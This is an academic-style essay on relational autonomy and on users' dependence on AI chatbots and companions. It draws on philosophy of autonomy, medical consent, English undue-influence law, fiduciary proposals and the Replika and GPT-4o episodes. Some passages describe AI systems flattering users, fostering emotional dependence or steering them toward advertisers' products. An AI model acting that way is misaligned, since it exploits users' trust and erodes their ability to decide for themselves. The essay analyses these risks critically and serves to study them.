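A person can also have the skills without believing that she has them. Trudy Govier observed that women who had survived rape or incest tended to blame themselves and doubt their judgement. She argues that autonomy requires a person to rely on her own reflection, which she can do only if she has a sense of her basic competence and worth. The account is causal, since other people damage a person's autonomy by damaging her self-trust.

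Carolyn McLeod argues that autonomy requires self-trust, which other people can weaken. Her example is Anna, who had a miscarriage at six weeks. Women in her position often hear that it was a blessing in disguise. Because the people around her didn't treat her grief as reasonable, Anna came to feel unable to make sense of her own emotions. McLeod adds that self-trust has to be justified, so someone who badly overrates her own judgement doesn't have the kind that autonomy requires. This makes McLeod's account constitutive, because autonomy then depends partly on a fact about the world, namely how good the person's judgement actually is.

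Benson describes an excitable, passionate woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her personality as a medical condition. She trusts both him and medicine, so she accepts the diagnosis and loses confidence in herself. She reasons as well as ever, but Benson thinks she has lost autonomy because she no longer regards herself as competent to answer for what she does.

On all three accounts, the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy if she defers because she thinks her own judgement, or she herself, counts for little. But Hill says she is proud. Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, says such a woman lacks self-worth in one sense, since she puts her own interests second, but has it in another, since she takes pride in playing her role well. Benson (2011), in *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, says the self-worth he requires needn't be of a liberal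 or egalitarian kind. This makes his view more tolerant, but it also makes it harder for him to say what the proud wife lacks.

In Ruth's case, it is hard to tell a loss of confidence from an accurate view of her own judgment. She may have been a sensible judge of people all along and talked herself out of believing it over the summer. Or she may have noticed, after three disastrous boyfriends, that she does need a second opinion about men.

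### Answering for oneself

Andrea Westlund holds that an autonomous person is disposed to hold herself answerable for the commitments she acts on, so she treats a fair challenge as something she owes a response to. On this account, the Deferential Wife lacks that disposition. If someone asks why she always does what her husband wants, she refers the questioner to what her husband thinks. In Westlund's phrase, she hears the challenge as "addressed through her to someone else".

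A deeply deferential person might still be good at arguing. Christman suggested that answerability is just an ability to sort through reasons, and Westlund replied that such a person can have that ability but doesn't expect herself to use it on her own behalf.

Westlund's standard is undemanding in other respects. According to Herr's *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy*, it doesn't require a person to give reasons on demand or to have examined her commitments in advance, and the dialogue may take place entirely in her own head. She also owes an answer only to critics whose relationship to her makes sense of their concern, such as a relative, a neighbour or a fellow citizen.

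Suppose a friend asks Ruth why she didn't apply for the job. If Ruth says that her mother needs her nearby, and listens when the friend suggests that her sister could do more, she is answering for herself, even if the chatbot first put her reasons together. But if she pastes the friend's message into the chatbot and sends back whatever it writes, she is treating the question as if it were meant for the chatbot and she were only passing it on. The reply she sends may well be more articulate than her own would have been.

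Westlund describes her view as formal, meaning that it doesn't favour any particular values. Benson disputes this, arguing that people who hold themselves answerable are already applying a standard to themselves, and that people disagree about when anyone owes an explanation. Westlund has partly conceded the point, suggesting that formal theories may favour particular values more than their defenders thought.

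A more damaging objection, which Stoljar makes in *Answerability*, is that answerability may be enough to make a person morally responsible but is not enough to make her autonomous. People can answer for lives over which they have very little control. People who have fully absorbed an oppressive norm can also often defend it confidently, as Benson's student might if anyone asked about the make-up.

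Westlund counts a person as autonomous if she would respond to a challenge, even if she lives where challenges are rare. Ruth has fewer people to question her than she had in March. On Westlund's view, losing them doesn't by itself make her less autonomous, but it does make it harder for anyone, including Ruth, to find out whether she is autonomous.

### Power over one's own life

Marina Oshana gives much more weight to circumstances. She holds that a slave is not autonomous, even if he is contented. Nor is a feudal serf, however thoughtful, because the lord of the manor controls his daily life. Oshana says that the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient."

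Oshana draws the opposite conclusion about a prisoner on the day of his release. In her view, even if he wants to go back to prison, where other people ran his life, he is now autonomous, provided he is mentally competent. Her theory limits the conditions in which an autonomous person can live but not what that person may desire, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes it from strong substantive theories, although Walsh groups them together.

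This account doesn't clearly settle whether Ruth is autonomous. She has money, legal rights and a home, and the chatbot can't punish her for ignoring it. In these ways she resembles the released prisoner. But Walsh also quotes Oshana's view that a person who "abdicates his choices" is not fully autonomous even if his capacity to choose remains intact. Ruth goes further than the prisoner who only wishes for direction, because she follows the chatbot's advice on every personal decision. Whether she has abdicated probably depends on how easily she could start deciding for herself again.

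Meyers thinks that theories like Oshana's underestimate some people, such as the "firebrand, adventure-loving resisters" who thrive on opposing the rules around them. Christman argues that Oshana builds an egalitarian political ideal into the definition of autonomy. Other critics worry that Oshana's view invites paternalism. Humphries (2025) defends accounts of this kind against that charge in *Defending Relational Autonomy*.

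### A dispute between Oshana and Westlund

Oshana's best-known test case is an imaginary woman living in Afghanistan under the Taliban before 2001. She believes that the Quran requires women to be subservient, and she has freely accepted that life. She may not earn her own living, has no legal custody of her children, and can travel only with a male relative and with permission. Any show of independence would bring swift and harsh punishment.

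According to Herr, Oshana grants that this woman may be capable of critical reflection and have good self-esteem, and that her original decision to accept this life may have been autonomous as a single choice. But Oshana denies that the woman is autonomous in the global sense, because she has no practical authority over how she lives.

Westlund considers a woman in the same position who takes criticism seriously, at least from people with some standing to offer it, but isn't persuaded by it. Westlund holds that this woman governs herself, and that her subordinate position doesn't by itself show otherwise. She would judge a neighbour differently if the neighbour lived the same way but had no view of her own to defend.

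If the woman lost her faith, she would still have to live as before, and it seems odd to say that someone governs her life when she has no way to change it. This favours Oshana's account. But if the regime fell and left her free to work and travel, then on Oshana's account she could become autonomous at once, without any change in her beliefs or in how she thinks about them. That will seem equally odd to anyone who thinks autonomy is about living by one's own values.

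Herr doubts that the debate should rely so heavily on this example. She cites research by Elaheh Rostami-Povey, who argues that the overwhelming majority of Afghan women resisted the Taliban's rules, openly or quietly. The minority who believed in the rules had higher status and helped enforce them on other women. Herr prefers to discuss real people, the women of Egypt's mosque movement, whom the anthropologist Saba Mahmood studied. These women organise religious lessons and try to cultivate modesty, patience and fear of God. Herr argues that neither Oshana nor Westlund can make good sense of them, because both theories are about self-government and these women are trying to become morally better.

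Ruth is imaginary too, so the same caution applies. A real user could tell an evaluator what she was trying to do with her life, and the evaluator might not have thought of it.

### Mackenzie's three dimensions

Catriona Mackenzie suspects that theorists talk past one another because they treat autonomy as a single thing. In her chapter for Veltman and Piper, she distinguishes three dimensions. *Self-determination* is having the freedom and opportunities to make and carry out choices that matter in one's life. *Self-governance* is having the skills to make choices that fit one's values and sense of who one is. *Self-authorization* is regarding oneself as entitled to decide. Oshana's theory is mostly about self-determination, Friedman's and Meyers's are about self-governance, and Westlund's and Benson's are about self-authorization.

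On this scheme, Oshana and Westlund can each be partly right. The woman under the Taliban has very little self-determination but may have a good deal of self-authorization. The reverse could be true of the Deferential Wife, who has options, given Garnett's assumptions, but may not think that her own view of them counts.

Mackenzie adds that autonomy can vary between areas of life, so someone might run a department at work but be controlled by her husband at home. The dimensions also affect one another. If a woman's family never takes her refusals seriously, she may stop believing she is entitled to refuse. In a later paper, *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority*, Westlund argues that a person's authority over her own choices depends partly on other people recognising it.

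The scheme gives no method for reaching an overall verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the scheme leaves open whether all three dimensions are necessary, and whether someone who satisfied only one could be fully autonomous. Suppose the chatbot has told Ruth all year that her decisions are hers to make, and she has come to believe it but has become worse at making them. Mackenzie's terms describe this well, but they don't determine whether Ruth is more or less autonomous than she was in March.

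### What an evaluator could ask about Ruth

An evaluator would need to find out something different under each theory. The table lists one question from each theory about Ruth's case, with an answer that would be a reason for concern.

| Theory | Question | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman: reflective endorsement | When Ruth didn't apply for the job, was she acting on what she cares about most? | Her career matters more to her than anything the chatbot mentioned. |
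| Meyers: autonomy skills | Can she still work out what she wants from life, and act on it, without the chatbot? | She copes with small decisions but wouldn't know how to begin on a large one. |
| Govier and McLeod: self-trust | Does she trust her own judgement about as much as it deserves? | She used to judge people well and now believes that she can't. |
| Benson: self-worth | Does she see herself as competent and worthy to answer for her choices? | She thinks her own view of her life isn't worth hearing. |
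| Westlund: answerability | When a friend questions a decision, does she treat it as her question to answer? | She forwards it to the chatbot and sends back the reply. |
| Oshana: practical control | Does she have the power, in fact, to direct the important parts of her life? | If she wanted to live differently, she would have no workable way of doing so. |
| Mackenzie: three dimensions | Since March, has she lost options, skills, or the sense that she is entitled to decide? | She has as many options as before but feels she needs permission to choose. |

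Ruth might do well on some of these and badly on others, and she might disagree with the evaluator about any of them. Lee (2022), in *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription*, discusses conflicts between a person's own experience of her autonomy and an outsider's verdict, and favours a dialogical approach to them. On that approach, the evaluator would presumably talk to Ruth before deciding she is wrong about herself.

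### Dependence is not the problem in itself

Relational theorists don't treat dependence as bad in itself, so none of the questions in the table is about how often Ruth uses the chatbot or whether she would miss it. Many of these theorists began by objecting to the ideal of the self-made man who needs nobody. Mackenzie holds that any adequate theory must be compatible with the facts of human vulnerability, dependency and care. On Friedman's and Meyers's accounts, a wish to rely on other people can be just as autonomous as a wish to manage alone. Even Oshana objects to the serf's situation because the lord controls his life, and a serf who merely needed protection would be in a different position.

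They do disagree about how much independence people should have. Friedman defends independence as a goal for people in subordinate positions, partly because it protects them from some kinds of harm. Nancy Hirschmann, who also contributed to Veltman and Piper's collection, is sceptical about relational autonomy. She argues that the idea of relational autonomy reflects a sexist pattern of child-rearing, in which girls learn to define themselves through caring for others and so miss the chance to develop an independent self. She thinks that whatever people gain from their relationships, they must in the end act for themselves.

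Garnett offers an account of what is wrong with the wife's deference that doesn't condemn dependence in general. He defines practical deference as a disposition to treat another person's desires as weighty reasons for action, whatever those desires are for. The wife would wear green if her husband liked green and blue if he liked blue. He argues that such deference puts her under her husband's rule, and he distinguishes it from love and from deference to experts. A patient who takes the tablets her doctor recommends relies on the doctor's knowledge and needn't care what the doctor would like.

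On this account, a person can autonomously choose a deferential relationship, but her life within it is less autonomous. Garnett compares such a life to a ghost-written book. Ruth's reliance looks more like the patient's than the wife's, at least if she follows the chatbot's advice because she thinks it is good. It would be closer to the wife's if she had started to worry about disappointing the chatbot.

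Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024) argue in *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy* that machines can be part of the network of relations that supports a person's autonomy. They think this is most likely when her human relationships are oppressive or dysfunctional and the machine is designed to make her stop and reflect. They warn against treating the machine's contribution as equal to a friend's. If Ruth's two friends had spent years telling her what to do, the chatbot's suggestion in March that she wait a day before answering her sister may have been the best support available to her.

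Patients and clients usually benefit from depending on their doctors and solicitors. But needing someone's help and trusting their judgement also makes it hard to refuse them, so people in medicine and law have had to decide when a patient's or client's agreement counts.

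## How do medicine and law judge consent given in a relationship of trust?

*Two models of implementing informed consent* (Lidz, Appelbaum and Meisel, 1988) describes two ways for a doctor to obtain a patient's consent. On the *event model*, the doctor obtains it once in each course of treatment and covers everything the law requires at that point, as when a patient signs a form the day before her operation. On the *process model*, the doctor informs the patient as part of their ongoing conversation about what is wrong with her and what to do about it. Many commentators had complained that informed consent interfered with the relationship between doctors and patients. Lidz and colleagues thought the problem might be how doctors usually obtained consent, and they saw many benefits in the process model.

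Suppose a doctor warns a woman with arthritis that a new drug can cause tiredness, and she agrees to start it in January. In March she mentions that she has been too tired to visit her grandchildren. A doctor who follows the process model will ask whether the relief from pain is worth the tiredness. She couldn't have answered that in January, because she didn't yet know what the tiredness would be like or what she would give up.

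The single-exchange standard treats each of Ruth's conversations much as the event model treats the January appointment. Her six months with the chatbot seem to fall short of the process model, even though they kept talking throughout. The doctor in March asks about the treatment itself, but as far as we know, the chatbot never asked Ruth how she felt about consulting it so often or whether she still rang her friends.

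### Helping patients to decide

Some medical ethicists now apply relational ideas of autonomy to consent. People buying a house talk to relatives who have bought one and pay for legal advice, but formal consent to treatment typically depends on one conversation with a doctor. In *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) say they think this reliance on a single conversation reflects a misunderstanding of how people make decisions. Levy and Wilkinson had already argued that people need "epistemic scaffolding", meaning other people and tools that help them understand a choice and apply their values to it. On their constitutive account, this support is part of autonomy itself. Allen and colleagues add that someone who holds an individual account of autonomy could still welcome the support because it helps patients understand.

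Allen and colleagues propose using a language model for part of the consent process, in four stages. The doctor first discusses the patient's goals and values with her. The patient then questions a clinically validated chatbot at home, for as long as she likes. The chatbot writes a report on what she asked, what worried her and what she may not have understood. The doctor reads the report, talks to her about the gaps and confirms her consent. Patients often don't ask questions that seem trivial, and some may find it easier to ask a chatbot. Allen and colleagues suggest that more patients might even refuse treatment, because nobody is there expecting them to agree.

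Allen and colleagues also warn that the chatbot could distort a patient's decision. The order of its questions could suggest how much quality of life she ought to give up to live longer. She might defer to the computer because it seems objective, or commercial interests might bias its answers towards profitable procedures. Comparing patients who used the chatbot with patients who didn't would not easily reveal these effects, because good support should change some decisions too. Allen and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether a decision fits the values the patient expressed earlier, whether she sticks to it after reconsidering, and whether she can explain it in terms of her own priorities.

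Checking Ruth's decision not to apply for the job against her earlier values would be useful, provided the evaluator goes back far enough. The decision may fit what she said about stress in August but fit poorly with what she said in March.

Allen and colleagues also discuss "autonomy atrophy", the worry that patients and doctors will lose abilities they no longer use. They compare it to Socrates' complaint in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would ruin people's memories. They think some loss may be acceptable if people and technology together make better decisions. That seems reasonable for explaining the risks of surgery, but it is less convincing for Ruth. She may be losing the ability Meyers describes, to work out what she wants from life, and she would need that ability to tell whether her decisions had got better.

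In this proposal a doctor sees the patient before and after she talks to the chatbot. Nobody does that for Ruth.

### How English law infers undue influence

English courts can set aside gifts, guarantees and other transactions for *undue influence*. The House of Lords gave the leading modern account in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), which lawyers call *Etridge (No 2)*. The case covered eight appeals. In each, a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for her husband's debts or his company's, and later said she had signed under his undue influence.

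Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the other judges supported, explained that a court looks into how a person came to intend the transaction. If someone produced that intention by unacceptable means, the law won't treat the resulting consent as "the expression of a person's free will".

The unacceptable means may be open pressure, such as an unlawful threat. But someone can also take unfair advantage of influence gained through a relationship, without threatening anyone. In a nineteenth-century case, a father who was short of money got his inexperienced children to pledge property due to them under a family settlement as security for his mortgage debts. The judge had no direct evidence of pressure but inferred it because the children were still under their father's control and seemed to know nothing about business. The father never came to court to explain himself, and the children won.

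A person who alleges undue influence has to prove it. She can prove *actual* undue influence by showing what the other party did to her. Or she can rely on *presumed* undue influence by showing that she placed trust and confidence in him, or that he had gained ascendancy over her, and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The burden of producing evidence then shifts to him, and if he has no satisfactory answer, the court infers that he abused his influence. Lord Nicholls found the label "presumed" a little confusing, because a person who complains of an abuse of trust can sometimes win even where the presumption isn't available to her.

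The law has no fixed list of relationships that can involve this kind of trust. Lord Nicholls mentioned reliance, dependence and vulnerability as other ways of describing what courts look for. For a few relationships, including those of doctor and patient, solicitor and client, and parent and child, the law presumes that one person had influence over the other and allows no evidence against it, but it doesn't presume that the person misused that influence. Husband and wife are not among these relationships, because there is nothing strange about a wife giving her husband a large financial benefit out of affection.

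A transaction calls for an explanation if the ordinary motives of people in that relationship don't readily account for it. Without this requirement, Lord Nicholls remarked, courts would have to suspect every birthday present from a child to a parent and every client's agreement to pay her solicitor's reasonable fees. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), which he relied on, the donor had given away almost everything she owned. The worse the transaction is for the vulnerable person, the better the explanation has to be. A transaction can call for an explanation even if it did that person no harm, but people seldom go to court over such transactions.

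A woman may fully understand the consequences of making a large gift and still be acting under someone's undue influence, so her understanding doesn't prevent a court from setting the gift aside. For the same reason, a court won't assume that advice from an independent solicitor removed the influence. The advice will normally have made her understand what she was about to do, but the court must decide as a separate question of fact whether it also had an "emancipating effect", so that the decision was no longer the product of the other person's influence.

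Faden and Beauchamp also treated understanding and freedom from control as separate conditions. English law adds a way for courts to infer from a relationship that someone did not consent freely, even if nobody can identify the particular words or occasion responsible. The single-exchange standard has no way to make this inference. The court still rules on one transaction, as it would under the single-exchange standard, but much of the evidence comes from the history between the two people, as it would under the pattern standard.

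The law requires less of a bank that wants to rely on the wife's signature. According to Estates Gazette, the bank should ask her which solicitor she wants and tell her that it will need his written confirmation that he has fully explained the transaction. The solicitor should normally try to make sure that she understands its nature and effect. Lord Bingham accepted that such steps would almost eliminate the risk that she had been misled, but would only reduce the risk that her husband had coerced her. He wanted clear, simple and workable requirements so that banks could keep lending against family homes. The test for the bank is therefore close to the event model.

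### What would count in Ruth's case?

Ruth could probably show trust and confidence, since by September she was asking the chatbot about every personal decision. A transaction would be harder to show. She gave nothing to anyone and signed nothing when she decided not to apply for the job, so a court would have nothing to set aside.

The test might still help an evaluator as an analogy. Ruth had ordinary motives, such as her mother's need to have her nearby, and they explain her decision well enough. If she had hoped for this job for years, it paid twice her salary, and the only reason she could give for her decision was that applying would be stressful, an evaluator would have reason to ask how she came to think so.

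*Conceptualising ‘Undue Influence’ in Decision-Making Support for People with Mental Disabilities* (Craigie, 2021) analyses the different approaches to undue influence across decisions about property, contracts, health, finances and accommodation. There may therefore be no single legal test to apply to AI influence.

The doctrine of undue influence fits payments better. An ordinary monthly subscription, like a solicitor's reasonable fee, needs no explanation. But Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, mentions a man whose wife found out that he had paid $10,000 for extras in a virtual girlfriend app. He may have been able to afford it and thought it money well spent, but a court would want evidence of that. Figueroa's own concern is undisclosed advertising inside companion chats, where the loss from any one sale is likely to look trivial and the damage appears only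 across many sales. Undue influence is poorly suited to that, because a £15 purchase hardly ever calls for an explanation.

It is also hard to say what would count as independent advice for Ruth. Suppose the chatbot recommended an expensive investment and she took the paperwork to a solicitor. He could make sure she understood the charges without learning why she wanted to buy. A second chatbot from another company would have no stake in the sale, but if she gave it only the first one's summary, it would rely on the same account of her life. An old friend who knew nothing about investments might do better, if she asked when Ruth had become interested in them and Ruth felt able to change her mind.

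Ruth's friends therefore matter even to someone who thinks her autonomy depends only on her own reflection. A judge would probably treat her losing touch with them as evidence rather than as a loss of autonomy in itself, because it is harder to show that she decided free of the chatbot's influence when nobody else was advising her.

### Does the chatbot's provider owe her anything?

The doctor and the solicitor in these examples are identifiable people with recognised duties. They are also *fiduciaries*, people the law requires to act loyally towards someone who depends on them. A fiduciary mustn't profit at that person's expense without her consent. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, notes that chatbots currently owe their users no such duty, so one could favour an advertiser without the user's knowledge. The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access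 to legal services* adds that a solicitor's client is protected by professional oversight and a complaints process, while someone who goes straight to an AI legal tool may have neither.

Undue influence may not avoid this difficulty. Trust between two particular people can be enough for it, but as Paterson and Bant (2026) point out in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, courts have generally applied it to influence between humans, whereas an AI isn't sentient and pursues purposes that humans have defined. Ruth trusts the chatbot, but any money goes to the company. The company differs from the husband in *Etridge* because no employee has ever spoken to her, and from the bank because it built the chatbot she trusts. A court could hold the company responsible for influence gained through its product, but that would extend the doctrine.

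If a court did so, the shift in the burden of proof would help users a good deal, because the provider knows how it trained the chatbot and who pays for recommendations, and Ruth doesn't. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) reports on a legal analysis that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published with the law firm AWO. The analysis tested UK law on four hypothetical cases, including a wellbeing assistant that fails to notice a user getting worse and a companion that gradually makes someone's politics more intolerant. Effective redress was hard to find in all four. Users would struggle to obtain evidence of how the assistant had behaved in their case, and it was unclear what standard of care a developer had to meet. Relying heavily on the assistant could even weaken a user's claim, because the law may expect her to have taken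 opportunities to limit the harm, whereas under *Etridge* that reliance would be part of her case.

Several legal scholars would rather impose a fiduciary duty. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), Marks thinks courts can do this now. He argues that an earlier proposal to treat digital platforms as "information fiduciaries" never took hold because platforms lacked the defined purpose, delegation and trusting vulnerability that fiduciary law requires. Companies that market AI as an adviser, therapist or companion encourage all three. Marks thinks a court should look at how the company marketed and designed the system, how the system presented itself, and how people relied on it. The duty would fall on the company that deployed the system, would forbid exploiting a user's emotional reliance, and would apply despite any disclaimer in the terms of service.

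Marks accepts that "a doctor bot is not a doctor" and doesn't think the company takes on all of a doctor's duties. If Ruth's provider advertised the chatbot as someone to turn to about family troubles, it might owe her loyalty in that role. The provider would have a better defence if it had sold her a general writing tool and she had come to treat it as an oracle.

Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, also want a duty of loyalty, in their case for AI agents that act for users, for example by booking a hotel. They doubt that the common law will supply it. The law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, and a company can be a user's legal agent only if she directly controls its actions, which she doesn't. They therefore want Congress to create the duty by statute, starting in fields such as healthcare and finance. They don't think disclosing conflicts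 of interest is enough, because a user needs time, skill and alternatives to use the information, and may never see the cheaper hotel that the AI agent passed over. They don't think private lawsuits are enough either, because each user's loss is usually small and hard to spot.

The disagreement is partly about different products. Marks focuses on trust and self-presentation, while Genasci Smith and colleagues would limit the duty to tasks a user has delegated. Ruth's chatbot gave advice but never acted for her, so their statute wouldn't cover it.

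Other people will object to the whole idea because a chatbot is a tool, and nobody expects loyalty from a tool. Erickson answers that a tool such as a hammer doesn't present itself as an adviser on every part of one's life, and that the duty can fall on the company anyway. He also answers the complaint that such duties are unworkable, saying that law firms and medical practices manage them. That answer is a little hasty, because a solicitor knows who her client is and what she has agreed to do for him, while a chatbot may go from correcting a user's spelling to discussing his divorce within a minute.

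Erickson gives more weight to the objection that a chatbot with a duty to protect a user's interests might overrule her wishes, for example by refusing to recommend a vape. He thinks the chatbot should warn her and then generally help, refusing only egregious requests. He concedes that it is hard to say which harms the chatbot should prevent.

A duty of loyalty would also fail to cover some of what worries people about Ruth. Suppose a charity ran her chatbot, made no money from it and kept her secrets. It would have no conflict of interest, yet Ruth might still have stopped ringing her friends. Erickson's broader duty to consider her well-being might require the charity to notice this, as the doctor noticed the tiredness in March. A company that earns more when Ruth talks to its chatbot for longer has a financial reason not to check whether she is losing touch with her friends.

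## What is different about a relationship with an AI that a company controls?

In February 2023 Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, released an update that removed sexually explicit role-play. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, reports that users returned to companions they had talked to for months or years and found them "cold", "distant" and "a different person". When a doctor retires, her patient starts again with someone new. Replika users instead continued the same relationship in the app, with a companion that the company had changed.

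Whether Luka wronged these users depends partly on whether the norms of friendship and love apply to chatbots. Users are often unsure. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) describes them as living in a "normative vacuum", with no settled conventions about what is acceptable. Some participants in the study wondered whether it was ethical to have a human partner and an AI partner at the same time.

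### Norms borrowed from human relationships

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Code That Binds Us*, start from what makes relationships between people inappropriate. They seek a minimum standard for relationships between users and AI assistants, and leave users to decide what kind of relationship, if any, they want beyond that. The chapter on appropriate relationships in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes the same approach, on the grounds that users may reasonably disagree about what makes a relationship with an assistant good.

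The minimum consists of four values. *Benefit* means that the relationship shouldn't consistently harm a person more than it helps her. *Flourishing* concerns whether the relationship leaves her room, over the longer term, to become the kind of person she wants to be. Manzini and colleagues base *autonomy* on the conditions for consent used in medicine. *Care* is a commitment to meeting another person's needs, and it matters most when one side has power over the other.

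Ruth's chatbot probably benefits her, since its advice was sound, but its effect on her flourishing is less clear. Manzini and colleagues worry about "frictionless" relationships, in which an assistant always agrees, so the user has little reason to question herself and may lose patience with people who make demands. They quote a Replika user who was glad not to have to deal with a partner's family, children or friends.

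Their concern about autonomy is mainly *emotional dependence*. Attachment to an AI can be as harmless as a child's attachment to a toy, but some users find it very hard, or impossible, to part with the assistant. Someone could exploit that attachment to get them to believe or do things they would otherwise reject. A company may produce the dependence without meaning to, because people tend to see human qualities in a chatbot whether they want to or not. The dependence is also one-sided, because a chatbot has no feelings for you to hurt, while a friend who manipulates you risks your anger and the loss of your trust.

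A user can also depend on an assistant materially. Manzini and colleagues imagine a visually impaired person who doesn't sign up for a healthcare assistance programme because her AI assistant already helps her get around the city. If the company then withdraws the assistant, she has neither. They think developers who let people become dependent should take steps to protect them if the service has to end. They also doubt that accepting the terms and conditions on the first day is enough, because a new user can't foresee everything she will come to use the assistant for.

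Manzini and colleagues admit that the analogy with human relationships is imperfect. An AI can't truly care for anyone if caring involves feeling concern, and some people want an AI precisely because it isn't human. The first three values still largely apply, since a user can lose money, skills or independence whether or not the AI feels anything. Care is different because it requires someone who can make and keep a commitment, and in practice that has to be the company.

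### Lange's argument about the provider

Lange thinks that philosophers who ask whether an AI could be a real friend have skipped an earlier question, which is who controls the relationship and from where. His argument can be set out in steps:

1. An interaction with an AI companion involves a user, an AI and a provider. The provider determines how the AI behaves, can change this without anyone's agreement, and can end it.
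2. The norms of personal relationships presuppose that each party's contributions are its own, that no outsider controls how either party behaves, and that no outsider can replace either party while the relationship carries on.
3. Because of the provider's power, interactions with AI companions meet none of these conditions.
4. Providers nevertheless design companions to make users expect what they would expect of a friend or partner, for example by giving the companion a warm persona and a memory of past conversations.
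5. It is wrong, unless something outweighs it, to cultivate expectations that one's own design cannot fulfil.
6. It is therefore wrong, unless something outweighs it, to design AI companions in this way.

Lange calls the provider's power "unilateral relationship revision power". He illustrates it with the scene in *Cyrano de Bergerac* where Cyrano hides beneath a balcony and feeds Christian the words that win Roxane's love. Even if Roxane knew about this, Lange argues, she couldn't hold Christian answerable for words that weren't his, and talking to him wouldn't reach Cyrano. A Replika user who complained to her companion about the update was in a similar position. Luka could apologise to her, but only as a company to a customer.

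The claim about control is true of most commercial products. Users often choose a companion's name and personality, but only from what the provider allows. Lange exempts a companion that someone runs on her own computer and controls herself. He also says the provider needn't determine each reply, as long as it sets the limits within which replies vary. But providers control their products less precisely than his argument may suggest. OpenAI didn't intend its April 2025 update to make GPT‑4o flatter users. It was able to withdraw the update within days, which supports Lange's claim about the power to revise. Still, it is odd to describe a personality that surprised its makers as simply their contribution.

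The claim about what personal norms presuppose is harder to assess. A nanny looks like a counterexample, because parents set her duties and can dismiss her, yet her relationship with the child is real. Lange replies that the parents control her role but can't change her temperament, so if they dislike it, they have to hire someone else.

A harder case is a woman whose father reads her letters to a friend, dictates parts of them and could stop them altogether. He has damaged the friendship, but most people would still think the two women owed each other loyalty. Lange can answer that the father's control is only partial, since his daughter can resist him. But if total control never occurs between people, we can't learn much from human relationships about what happens to the norms when it does. Lange then has to rely on his point about answerability, that nobody in the conversation can be blamed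 or forgiven for the change.

The claim about design fits companion apps better than it fits Ruth's general-purpose chatbot. Lange thinks a weaker version of his argument applies when a provider can foresee that people will use such a chatbot as a companion and lets them. The provider should then either steer them away from this or accept the obligations that come with it.

To support the moral principle in step 5, Lange imagines a financial firm that gives its advisers scripts for winning clients' trust. The clients confide their fears and come to rely on their advisers, while the firm keeps the right to reassign any adviser or change the script. Lange argues that the firm takes on obligations to these clients, and that a disclaimer in the contract doesn't cancel them. He thinks something would still be objectionable even if the firm gave notice of every change and paid fair compensation.

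This seems right about the firm, but a companion's provider may be able to fulfil what it leads users to expect. Lange himself recommends advance notice of changes to a companion's personality, a period in which users can opt out, and help moving elsewhere if the service closes. A company that bound itself to keep an old version running would satisfy a user who mainly wanted her companion to stay the same. If the company broke its promise, she would still have nobody in the conversation to forgive, but we don't know how many users want someone they could forgive.

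One objection is that users know they are talking to a commercial product. Lange replies that the design produces the expectations whatever users believe about it. That is plausible for feelings, since people cry at films they know are fiction. But he also says the expectations are *warranted*, and a user who remembers the Replika update has little warrant for assuming her companion will never change. His argument is therefore strongest against a product that tells users "I'll always be here for you", his own example, and weaker against one that regularly reminds them it may change.

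### Domination and the freedom to leave

Lange's argument resembles one that republican philosophers make about domination. Philip Pettit holds that a person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere arbitrarily in her choices, even if he never uses it. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still dominated, because he needs the master's permission.

Lange accepts that a provider's control over a companion meets Pettit's conditions for arbitrary interference, but his argument doesn't depend on this. A provider might have the same power over a product that didn't encourage attachment. The provider would then dominate its users without committing the wrong Lange describes, which is cultivating expectations it can't meet.

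The domination argument may be more useful for a question about autonomy, because a person can be badly let down and still run her own life perfectly well. On an individual account, a power that the provider never uses doesn't affect Ruth's own reflection. But Oshana's account requires actual control over the important parts of one's life, so the same power could matter a great deal if enough of Ruth's life came to depend on the chatbot.

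But Ruth can close the app, unlike the slave, who can't leave his master. So how much the provider's power matters depends on how hard it is for a user to leave. In March, leaving would have been very easy for Ruth. The visually impaired user who had passed up other help would find it much harder, and would be in real trouble if the company withdrew the product, as OpenAI later did with GPT‑4o.

Users can also find it hard to leave when the company does nothing to keep them. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, point out that AI companions have no natural endpoint, whereas people die or move away. They quote a Replika user who knew the companion was a program but still worried that it would be alone, or would cease to exist, if the user stopped talking to it. Knox and colleagues suggest borrowing an idea from the Tamagotchi, a digital pet of the 1990s.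 Some Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and left home, which gave their owners a happier ending than watching them die.

### How a companion affects a user's view of herself

People learn what they are like partly from how others treat them. Someone whose friends laugh at her jokes may conclude that she is funny. Muriel Leuenberger argues in *Who Am I When You're a Bot?* (2026) that AI companions can shape a person's view of herself in the same way, and that this carries risks and opportunities.

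*How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, a summary of the article, compares talking to a companion with keeping a diary. A user can go over an embarrassing or traumatic experience as often as she needs, without tiring or upsetting a listener, and may notice that she has been deceiving herself. She can try out sides of herself that she would hide from other people. Praise from the companion may also make her more confident.

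The risks come largely from the same features. A companion that puts up with cruelty may lead a user to think his behaviour is tolerable. It has only what he chooses to tell it and can't ask anyone who saw what he did. Users may lose the habit of empathy because the companion needs none. Many also feel ashamed of a relationship that other people look down on.

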